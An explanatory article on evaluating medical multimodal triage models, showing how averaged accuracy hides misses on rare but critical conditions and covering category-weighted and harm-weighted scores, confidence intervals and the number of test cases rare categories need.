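# Performance gaps between specialties in medical multimodal models, and how to detect failures in rare but critical categories

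## Medical triage models and how they are tested

A medical multimodal model takes in medical images and text and answers in words. Researchers and companies propose such models for triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where the patient should go. A patient with sudden chest pain may have a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it, which can kill within hours if untreated. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) gave four openly available models the chest X-ray of a patient with this condition and asked each whether it showed a pneumothorax. Two answered yes and described the visible edge of the lung, while the other two answered no. One of the models that missed it, HuatuoGPT-Vision, added that the lung fields were "well-expanded" and that the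 structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. A nurse reading that answer would have little reason to doubt it, and the patient might well go home.

A good overall score would give no warning. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 1,000 of its own X-rays, ten of which show a collapsed lung. If the model misses all ten and gets everything else right, it scores 99%. (HuatuoGPT-Vision did poorly overall on Kale and Bajwa's own test, 53% where guessing gives 50%, but that test held as many X-rays with each finding as without it. On the natural mix of patients, where most people do not have most conditions, a strong tendency to answer no looks like accuracy.)

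### What a model takes in and puts out

In a typical multimodal model, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers. A language model processes those numbers and the words of the question, and produces an answer piece by piece. MedGemma, one of the two models that found the collapsed lung, combines the language model Gemma 3 with an image encoder adapted to medicine.

Test inputs vary considerably. Kale and Bajwa gave each model one X-ray and one yes/no question, and told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly. Exam-style tests supply a short patient history, one or more images and a list of possible answers. The ClinMM-Bench test set, introduced in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), releases the history and images over five or six rounds of dialogue, and the model has to revise its diagnosis as it goes.

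A model may answer a question about an image without relying on the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. The researchers then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of them correctly without it, compared with 20% for random guessing, perhaps because it had seen the published questions in training or because some diagnoses are likely even without the image. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but the problem lies as much in the questions, because a model can earn part of a high score on an image test from the text alone.

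### Three triage tasks

"Triage" covers three rather different jobs, and skill at one does not carry over to the others.

The narrowest triage task is flagging an urgent image. Emergency departments typically read scans in the order they arrive. Triage software examines each new scan and, if it detects something dangerous, alerts a specialist or moves the scan up the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats this software as a separate device type. Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification*, the software passes on only the alert or the new order, and no other information from the image. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss leaves the patient waiting in the ordinary queue, though it could do more harm if staff come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

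When a model advises a patient how soon to seek care, there may be no clinician to check its answer. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this advice using written messages and cases without images, and sorts the right answers into four levels: stay at home and watch the symptoms, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. A model has to recognise the danger and then give the right instruction, and it can succeed at the first step but fail at the second. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, named early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

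*Dental-TriageBench* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose which specialists a patient needs, using 246 patients of dental school clinics. The model receives a panoramic X-ray of the jaws and the patient's complaint, and must choose referrals from 22 labels grouped into 8 broader domains. Almost four in five of the patients needed more than one domain, and the average was 2.6. Someone who comes in about one aching tooth may have other problems on the X-ray that cause no pain yet. The image does matter in this test, as does the complaint, since all three models that He and colleagues tried did worse when either was withheld.

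### Counting the errors

The usual measures are all calculated from a small table of counts. In the invented example below, a model is tested on 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a collapsed lung and need emergency care.

| | Model advises emergency care | Model advises waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs emergency care | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Patient does not need it | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The model classifies 972 of 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 97.2%. Its recall (often called sensitivity in medical papers), the share of true cases that it finds, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, is 970 out of 990, or 98%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, here 59%. Kale and Bajwa preferred it because it exposes a model that always gives the same answer. A program that classified all 1,000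 patients as able to wait would have an accuracy of 99%, higher than that of the model in the table. But its recall would be zero and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would also have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The eight patients in the top row whom the model tells to wait are under-triaged, meaning that the advice is less urgent than they need. The twenty in the bottom row whom it sends to the emergency department are over-triaged, meaning that the advice is more urgent than they need. Under-triage can delay care for a serious condition, while over-triage crowds emergency departments and takes up staff time. Accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. In AcuityBench, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 had similar accuracy on clear cases (78.0% and 77.2%), but GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% of them and GPT-5.4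 only 8.5%.

Under-triage rates can also mislead because they depend on which cases the tester divides by. Linzmayer and colleagues calculate their percentages from all clear cases, including people who needed no care. By that method, the model in the table under-triages 0.8% of patients, but its eight errors are 80% of the ten patients who needed emergency care.

An omission is care that the patient needed but the model did not recommend. The table also works for omissions if "needs emergency care" is changed to "needs an oral surgeon". The eight missed cases are then omitted referrals. A patient may need several kinds of care, so a model can make several omissions for one patient, and it can recommend the right care for the main complaint while omitting the rest.

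### Specialties, conditions and findings

To score a model by category, testers must first decide whether to group cases by specialty, condition or finding. A specialty is a branch of medicine, such as neurology. A condition is what the patient has, and a finding is something visible on an image. The same finding can occur in several conditions that different specialists treat. For example, heart failure, infection and cancer can all cause fluid around the lung.

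Kale and Bajwa sorted by finding, whereas ClinMM-Bench sorts its 1,089 cases into eight specialties and labels 679 of them "radiology". Radiology is defined by its use of imaging, so its cases can involve any organ and any degree of danger. A model's radiology score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can spot any particular emergency.

Narrower labels have the same problem. In November 2026 the FDA cleared triage software for nine findings on CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray scans) of the abdomen and pelvis. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, lists among them a fractured tailbone, a perforated bowel and a collapsed lung. A tailbone fracture is painful and usually heals by itself. A perforated bowel leaks its contents into the abdomen and often needs surgery the same day. A single score for "abdominal CT" would count a missed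 tailbone fracture and a missed perforated bowel equally. Even one finding can contain hidden subgroups, which are unlabeled groups of cases on which a model may do worse. For example, some of the collapsed-lung images in the collection that Kale and Bajwa used show patients who already had a chest drain.

### Rare and critical categories

Rare and critical are separate properties of a category. A category is rare if few patients fall into it, and critical if missed or delayed care can cause death or lasting harm.

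| | Common among patients | Rare among patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | Stroke | Collapsed lung |
| **Not critical** | Tooth decay | Fractured tailbone |

Where a condition falls in the grid depends on the setting and the severity of the case. A collapsed lung is rare in family practice but common in a trauma unit, and a small one may heal without treatment. Still, the grid shows that the main problem for testing is conditions that are both rare and dangerous. If a model misses strokes, there will soon be enough misses for someone to notice, while missing tailbone fractures does limited harm. Each missed collapsed lung may be fatal, but there are so few cases that the misses barely change the overall score.

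A category can also be scarce in a test set without being rare among patients. Emergency medicine has 23 cases in ClinMM-Bench, about 2% of the total. That share doesn't reflect how many people visit emergency departments, because the cases come from published case reports, which doctors write about unusual patients. Kale and Bajwa wanted equal numbers of X-rays for each sex, age band and finding, and started from a public collection of 112,120 images. Pneumonia is common and dangerous in old men, but they found only five X-rays of men aged 80 and over that the collection labelled as pneumonia, so they dropped pneumonia from the test.

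A condition that is rare among patients can also be well represented in a test set. The same test held 432 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 432 without, far more collapsed lungs than an ordinary sample of that size would contain, because Kale and Bajwa chose them deliberately. Testers can therefore remedy scarcity in a test set by collecting cases, though this takes longer when the condition is rarer among patients.

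### Use in late 2026

Much of the triage software patients now encounter does only part of what a full multimodal model would. Consumer chatbots are the most widely used kind. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported within weeks of releasing ChatGPT Health in January 2026 that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information and guidance. OpenAI began a wider US launch in July, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) invites users to connect their medical records and Apple Health data.

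Hospitals are using AI for telephone triage and in emergency departments. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. This measures workload but does not show whether any urgent caller waited too long. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study in which emergency nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care. In Britain, the NHS plans to have AI direct patients to services through its app by April 2028, according to Pkhakadze (2026), in *NHS Embraces Algorithmic Patient Routing*.

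Research on medical triage models is promising but limited. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In the four studies they could pool, the models ranked a patient who later became critically ill above one who did not about 87% of the time. They concluded that such figures do not show that the models improve patient outcomes or are ready for routine use.

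Image flagging has the most official recognition. Youn counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices in the FDA's registry in March 2026, and radiology has long dominated that list. A recent addition, made by the company Aidoc, checks body CT scans for 14 conditions. It runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The FDA (2026) cleared the tool in January. Since 1 October, Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, has paid hospitals extra for eligible uses (Imaging Technology News, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model*, 2026).

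Results for single findings do exist for this tool. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, a copy of FDA data, gives those for diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. The tool needed a recall above 80% to pass and reached 98.6% (95% confidence interval 95.1% to 99.8%). But the company announced a mean recall of 97% over 11 newly cleared findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. The article also gives the highest of the 11 values but not the lowest, so a hospital reading it could not tell which emergency the software misses most often.

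## What an average over specialties hides

Aidoc's mean recall of 97% over 11 findings could come from eleven findings at 97% each, or from ten at 98.5% and one at 82%. Averaging hides this difference, and how much else it hides depends on which average the tester chooses.

### Four ways to combine category scores

Suppose a test covers K categories of emergency. Category k has nₖ true cases and the model finds cₖ of them, so its recall for that category is Rₖ = cₖ ÷ nₖ. Testers can combine the K recalls into one number in several ways.

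| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case-weighted average (micro) | Σcₖ ÷ Σnₖ | How likely is the model to find the emergency in a random emergency patient from this test? |
| Category-weighted average (macro) | ΣRₖ ÷ K | How likely is it to do so in a random patient from a random category? |
| Worst-category score | the smallest Rₖ | How low does recall fall in the model's weakest category? |
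| Harm-weighted score | Σ(fₖ × mₖ × hₖ) | How much harm do the model's misses cause among the patients it will see? |

In the last row, fₖ is the share of patients who have condition k, mₖ is the miss rate (1 − Rₖ) and hₖ is the average harm of one miss. Here a lower score is better. The formula counts only misses, so a model that sent everybody to the emergency department would score zero. False alarms therefore need a separate measure.

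The interpretation of the two averages as random draws comes from *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024). The paper also shows that category-weighted recall equals the accuracy a model would have if every category were the same size.

People who choose a case-weighted or category-weighted average are also choosing how much harm to assign to a miss in each category, usually without meaning to. If every miss does equal harm, a harm-weighted score ranks models the same way as the case-weighted average, provided the test has the same mix of patients as the hospital. If a condition that is ten times rarer is also ten times worse to miss, frequency cancels out of the formula, and the harm-weighted score gives the same ranking as the category-weighted average.

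### Two models with the same recall

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 patients, 420 have an emergency. Eight common categories have 50 cases each, and one rare category has 20. The table assumes each model's misses in the common categories are spread as evenly as possible.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the common categories | 388 of 400 (97%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |
| Found in the rare category | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
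| Case-weighted recall | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Category-weighted recall | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| Worst-category recall | 30% | 90% |

Models A and B each miss 26 patients. The rare category makes up less than 5% of the emergencies, but it accounts for 14 of A's misses and two of B's.

Accuracy is even less informative. Say both models have a specificity of 95%, so that each correctly clears 9,101 of the 9,580 patients without an emergency. A's accuracy is then 94.95%. If A found all 20 rare cases, its accuracy would rise by only 0.14 percentage points, to 95.09%. Correctly clearing another 15 patients without an emergency would raise it more. Performance on a category can't change accuracy by more than that category's share of patients, which is 0.2% for the rare cases.

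The same dilution affects statistics about doctors. In *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms*, Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of spinal abscess, a pocket of infection that can press on the spinal cord and paralyse the patient. The same number of serious harms equals 61% of misdiagnosed spinal abscesses, 34% of all spinal abscesses, or 0.0005% of all healthcare encounters.

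The model with the higher average can also be worse at finding a particular emergency. Of the models that Kale and Bajwa tested on chest X-rays, MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8% against 62.0% for the runner-up, Lingshu. But it found only 38% of the collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67%. A category-weighted average would not help, because this test had the same number of X-rays for every finding, so the two averages are equal.

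### What the category-weighted average corrects

Model A's category-weighted recall is four points below B's, which is a warning but does not show which category is failing. A third model that found 45 of 50 cases in every common category and 18 of 20 in the rare one would score 90.0%, almost the same as A, with no failing category. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing methods, gives a similar example with three classes and 100 cases. Overall recall is 80.0%, category-weighted recall is 74.4%, and only the separate class scores show that one class has a recall of 50%.

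Good results in one category can also offset bad results in another. Opitz re-examined a competition that ranked 37 systems by category-weighted recall on labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. A joint winner had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three categories. The fifth-placed system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, with slightly higher accuracy. Someone who didn't know which category would matter most in use might well prefer the fifth.

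As a remedy, Opitz discusses replacing the ordinary mean of the K recalls with their geometric mean, the K-th root of their product. Low recalls then pull the score down more. Model A drops from 89.6% to 85.1% while B stays at about 93.5%, and any model with zero recall in some category scores zero overall. This helps detect a failure but still doesn't show which category it is in.

Readers need a score's formula as well as its name, because the same name can refer to different calculations. Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct. Two calculations are called "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the categories, and the other averages precision and recall over the categories first, then computes F1 from those averages. According to Opitz, the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a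 scale from 0 to 1. Opitz also checked 42 overview papers from language-processing competitions and found a formula for the chosen metric in fewer than a quarter.

Even when everyone agrees on the formula, a category-weighted average corrects for how rare a category is but not for how dangerous it is to miss. In He and colleagues' dental referral test, models did much better on frequent labels such as oral surgery and gum disease than on rarer ones such as bridges, implants and crowns, which helps to explain why macro F1 differed from micro F1. Missing a referral for a crown seldom endangers a patient, but crowns count as much in the macro score as oral surgery, which treats spreading infections of the jaw.

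### Where one category ends and the next begins

Category-weighted averages also depend on how the tester defines the categories. The table below shows scores for the same answers from models A and B under four category schemes. Case-weighted recall is 93.8% for both models in every row.

| Scheme | A, category-weighted | B, category-weighted | A, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine categories, as above | 89.6% | 93.6% | 30% |
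| Eight common categories merged into one | 63.5% | 92.0% | 30% |
| Each common category split into equal halves | 93.1% | 93.8% | 30% |
| Rare category merged into a common one | 94.6% | 93.9% | 79% |

Model A's score ranges from 63.5% to 94.6%, although none of its answers has changed. It even scores higher than B in the bottom row, where categories are merged. The same can happen in a benchmark when an unusual emergency is counted under a broad specialty. Here, the merger changes 14 missed patients out of 20 to 15 out of 70, which makes a failing category look mediocre.

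Real data show a similar pattern. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines an existing model for detecting hip fractures, which had a recall of 98.1% on 643 fractures. When the fractures were grouped by location, the weak group was cervical fractures, those through the neck of the thigh bone (91.1% recall on 81 cases). When they were grouped by how far the bone had moved, it was subtle fractures (90.0% recall on 38 cases). A tester who used only one of these groupings would have missed the other weak group.

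Finer categories aren't always better, because smaller groups are more likely to score very low by chance. This affects the worst-category score most, since it is the lowest category's score. Doctors can choose the categories before anyone runs the model, based on which conditions need different action or a different level of urgency. A developer who chooses the categories after seeing the results can get almost any category-weighted score in the table.

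### The same model at another hospital

A and B tie at 93.8% only because of the test's case mix, meaning the proportions in which different conditions occur. If r is the share of emergencies that fall in the rare category, A's overall recall in percent is 97 − 67r and B's is 94 − 4r. The two are equal only when r = 1/21, which is the example's 20 in 420.

At a hospital where 1% of emergencies are of the rare kind, model A has an overall recall of 96.3% and model B 94.0%, so A looks like the better purchase. At a specialist centre where 25% are rare, the same models have an overall recall of about 80% and 93%. A vendor's overall recall therefore applies only to hospitals with a similar mix of cases, and benchmarks rarely match any hospital's mix.

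The effect is just as large for people. Newman-Toker and Wang's review puts the error rate in radiology at roughly 30% among abnormal X-rays, but 3.5% to 4% in typical practice, where most X-rays are normal.

Category-weighted recall stays the same when only the proportions change, so A keeps its 89.6% at both hospitals. The recalls for each category are even more useful, because a hospital can multiply each one by that category's share of its own cases and add the results to get the overall recall to expect locally. It can't do this from the vendor's 93.8%.

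The calculation assumes that recall within each category is the same at the second hospital, which is a safer assumption for some tasks than for others. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) separates diagnosis, which infers a present disease from its signs, from prognosis, which predicts a later outcome from the patient's current state. When the case mix changes, a diagnostic model should still rank the sick above the healthy equally well, though its stated probabilities may become wrong. For prognosis, the probabilities should stay accurate but the quality of the ranking may change. Recall for collapsed lungs should therefore carry over better than recall for patients who will later need intensive care. Recall for collapsed lungs may still fall if the second hospital sees smaller ones that are harder to spot.

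### Should common conditions dominate the score?

A serious objection to focusing on rare categories is that harm to each patient matters equally, and common conditions have the most patients. A model that detects more cases of common conditions may therefore prevent more deaths, even if it performs very poorly on a rare one. On this view, common conditions should dominate the average, as they do when it is weighted by number of cases.

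The best figures on misdiagnosis largely support the objection. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because a dangerous disease is missed or diagnosed late. For each of 15 diseases, it multiplies the number of new cases by the rate of serious harm from misdiagnosis. The estimated total for all diseases is 795,000 people, and stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer account for 38.7% of it.

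| Disease | New cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% | 21,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

Doctors miss most spinal abscesses at first, and still the disease adds only about 5,000 harms. By these estimates, a tool that cut the stroke miss rate by a single percentage point would prevent roughly 5,000 serious harms. If the same tool missed every spinal abscess, it would add roughly 3,000. The country would be better off with it. (The inputs are uncertain: the plausible range for stroke alone runs from 51,000 to 148,000 harms.)

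The objection does not apply to all uncommon diseases. Aneurysm and dissection of the aorta, the body's main artery, are about one-thirteenth as common as heart attacks but cause twice as much serious harm, because doctors miss them much more often. A tester who set priorities by frequency alone would wrongly rank heart attacks above them.

Weighting misses by their harm could in principle overturn the objection. Suppose model C finds all 20 rare cases but only 340 of the 400 common ones. It misses 14 fewer rare cases than A but 48 more common ones, so it does less harm than A only if missing a rare case is more than 48 ÷ 14, or about 3.4, times as harmful as missing a common one. B misses 12 fewer rare cases than A and 12 more common ones, so it does less harm than A if missing a rare case is at all more harmful than missing a common one.

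Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a rough medical truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, which would generally give rare categories larger weights. Among diseases that are all dangerous, the gap seems much smaller than a ratio of 3.4. In the 2023 estimates, a missed stroke leads to death or permanent disability about 56% of the time, and a missed spinal abscess about 59%. Across all 15 diseases, the range is only about 42% to 63%.

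But part of that similarity comes from the method. Few studies of single diseases had measured harm, so Newman-Toker and colleagues started from one general rate of harm per error and adjusted it with severity data from malpractice claims. They also counted death and the loss of one eye equally, as serious harms. Giving them separate weights could change the ratios considerably.

### Where harm weights come from

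The weights in use are partly measured and partly chosen. *Incorporating harms into the weighting* (Zrelak, Utter and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) revised a hospital safety score. The old score weighted each kind of complication by how often it happened, so accidental cuts and punctures had 43.9% of the weight and hip fractures after surgery had 0.18%.

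For the new score, the researchers used Medicare records to estimate how much each complication raised the chance of outcomes such as death or a long stay in a nursing facility. They multiplied each increase by the outcome's severity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Death counts as 1, a stay of 26 days or more in a nursing facility as 0.25, and readmission to hospital within 30 days as 0.01. When no published severity existed, they derived one from rankings by eleven clinicians. They added these products to get the harm of one complication, then multiplied that harm by the number of events to get the complication's weight in the score.

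Hip fractures rose from 0.18% to about 1% because AHRQ changed the definitions of the complications at the same time. Under the new definitions, frequency alone would have given hip fractures 1.2%, so the harm weights slightly reduced their share. Kidney failure requiring dialysis had the highest harm per event, but its weight rose only from 2.0% to 4.1%. Harm weighting had a large effect on common complications, with bleeding falling from 25.7% to 8.5% and sepsis rising from 12.0% to 21.6%. In the current weights, published in AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), kidney failure and fractures from falls in hospital each have about 5.1%, because kidney failure is two and a half times as harmful per event but the fractures are two and a half times as frequent.

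Tests of medical AI rely more on judgement. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful omissions, multiplies its omission scores by 4.0 for emergencies in which the first hour is critical, by 3.0 to 3.5 for medication and mental health crises, and by 1.0 for control cases that call for caution. A weight ratio of 4 to 1 would favour model C over model A, but 4 to 3 would favour A, so the ranking depends on which of these labels the rare and common categories receive.

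*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had three physicians rate each possible action in 100 consultations on a nine-point scale, and reports 95.5% agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 all count as agreement that a doctor should recommend the action, but omitting it is a mild error at 7, a moderate one at 8 and a severe one at 9. Physicians who were counted as agreeing could therefore differ on whether an omission was mild or severe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they call an error severe only if all three physicians did.

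One safeguard is to vary the weights and check whether the ranking changes. Zrelak and colleagues randomly shifted their severity weights by up to 15%, a thousand times, and more than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. This suggests that small errors in the weights have little effect, but it doesn't settle a larger disagreement, such as whether a missed spinal abscess is as bad as a missed stroke or four times worse. The break-even ratio is more useful there, because each side can check whether its own weight lies above or below it.

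The objection is strongest when a hospital must choose one model for everyone and a miss does similar harm in every category. Hospitals often have other options, and some will also want a minimum standard for each dangerous condition. Newman-Toker and colleagues note that medical experts generally regard a miss rate of about 0.5% to 1% as acceptable for dangerous diseases. Model A misses 70% of cases in the rare category, and its performance on stroke does not lower that rate.

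A hospital could also run models A and B together and raise an alarm whenever either of them does. The pair would find at least 388 of the common cases and 18 of the rare ones, so it would miss at most 14 patients instead of 26. False alarms would rise from 479 to as many as 958, which may or may not be acceptable. Both models have an overall recall of 93.8%, so comparing that figure alone would give no reason to consider combining them.

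## How many test cases a rare category needs

In the example of models A and B, the rare category had 20 cases, of which A found 6 and B found 18. Twenty cases are enough to tell these two models apart. They are not enough to call B safe, because a model that scores 18 out of 20 could have a true recall of anything from about 70% to 97%. (True recall is the share that the model would find among an unlimited number of similar cases. A test score only estimates it.)

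### Confidence intervals for small numbers

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the score and n is the number of cases. It assumes that scores from repeated tests follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small samples. For a model that finds two cases out of two, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, even though two cases are too few to show that the model finds every case.

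Statisticians have two common replacements. With z = 1.96, the limits of the Wilson interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The extra terms pull the centre of the range towards 50% and stop it from shrinking to zero width. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true recall at which a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. A model with recall R finds two out of two with probability R², and R² = 0.025 gives R = 16%. Two correct out of two is therefore compatible with a model that misses about five cases in six.

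| Cases found | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% |
| 6 of 20 (model A) | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% | 12% to 54% |
| 18 of 20 (model B) | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared confidence-interval methods on simulated language-model tests with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well at every size tested, down to three questions.

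The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval can be unreliable even with large samples. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) give the example of an event with a true rate of 0.5%, which is about the miss rate that experts accept for a dangerous disease. The formula's interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

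For 40 cases or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a closely related one. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its intervals are usually wider than necessary, but it guarantees at least 95% coverage, which Wilson doesn't. Wilson therefore seems better for describing scores, and Clopper-Pearson for claiming that a model is safe on a deadly condition.

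Intervals in published medical evaluations can be extremely wide. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of models that read heart ultrasound, the interval for balanced accuracy is 21 percentage points wide for white patients. For other racial and ethnic groups it is between 67 and 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible score.

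### Ruling out a high miss rate

If a model's true miss rate for a condition is q, the chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a test with no misses is good evidence that the miss rate is lower than q. This takes 59 cases for q = 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, and 299 cases for q = 1%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n cases with no miss, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations without a death. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations has shown only that the death rate is probably below 5%. Drug-safety staff also apply the rule to subgroups of patients.

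These limits put all of the 5% risk of error on one side because the only concern is that the miss rate is too high. The intervals in the table above put 2.5% on each side, and that stricter standard requires 72 cases instead of 59.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases, if no misses | Cases, if one miss | Cases, if two misses | Visits to collect the cases, if no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 145,000 |
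| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 295,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,495,000 |

The last column is for a condition that occurs once in 5,000 emergency visits. A department with 80,000 visits a year would need nearly four years to collect 59 cases and almost 19 years to collect 299, by which time it would probably have replaced the model several times.

Fifty-nine cases is a minimum. A fairly good model with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of completing 59 cases without a miss (0.98⁵⁹), so its developer should plan for a larger test. The tester has to fix the test size and the number of permitted misses beforehand, because adding cases after every miss until the result passes would give a bad model many chances to pass by luck.

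### Collecting rare cases on purpose

The practical alternative to waiting is oversampling, or putting more cases of a rare condition into the test set than chance would supply. Hospitals can search their stored records for confirmed cases and pool them with other hospitals. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built such a test set from 41,168 chest X-rays. They drew 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all the available images where there were fewer, for a total of 1,757. By the arithmetic above, a model that missed none of 35 cases would be unlikely to have a miss rate above about 8%.

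Oversampling a category does not change recall within it if the tester draws its cases at random. In practice the draw is rarely quite random, because records contain only the cases that somebody eventually diagnosed, and those may be easier to spot than the ones everybody missed.

Any figure that mixes categories changes with how common each category is, sometimes drastically. Suppose a test set has 300 patients with a rare emergency and 300 without it. The model finds 270 of the emergencies and raises 15 false alarms, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. If one patient in 5,000 has the emergency in practice, the same model will raise about 250 false alarms and 0.9 true ones per 5,000 patients, so about one alarm in 280 will be correct.

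Reweighting makes this correction by multiplying each group's results by its share of patients, the same calculation that gives a hospital its expected local recall. In the example, the group without the emergency gets 4,999 times the weight of the group with it. A hospital that skips this step could easily buy a model that raises so many false alarms that staff soon learn to ignore them.

### Dividing a fixed number of cases

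Experts have to label every test case, so most projects can pay for only a limited number. The best way to divide them among categories depends on which score the tester wants to estimate precisely. The classical method for estimating one overall score is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies to model evaluation. This method takes cases from each category in proportion to N × S, where N is the category's size among real patients and S is the standard deviation of the scores within it. For a right-or-wrong score with recall R, S is √(R(1 − R)).

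Neyman allocation can be a bad choice for a rare emergency. Suppose 99% of emergencies are common ones with an expected recall of 95%, 1% are rare ones with an expected recall of 70%, and the test set will have 600 cases. The table gives the standard error of each estimate, which is its typical distance from the true value.

| Allocation | Common cases | Rare cases | Error in overall recall | Error in rare-category recall |
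|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to real patients | 594 | 6 | 0.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Neyman | 588 | 12 | 0.9 points | 13.2 points |
| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Equal precision | 111 | 489 | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |

Neyman allocation gives the rare category 12 cases, because an error there hardly affects the overall score. Estimating every category equally precisely requires cases in proportion to R(1 − R), regardless of how common each category is. Giving each category the same number of cases is a sensible compromise here, since it makes the overall estimate only slightly worse and the estimate for the rare category five times better.

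Neyman's formula can also allocate more test cases to rare categories if the tester's target measure gives them extra weight. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves that, for forecasts of rare events, weighting rare cases to cancel their rarity changes the best split from proportional to equal, provided that scores vary equally among rare and common cases. A category-weighted average reweights cases similarly, so a tester who reports one has good reason to collect roughly equal numbers of cases from each category.

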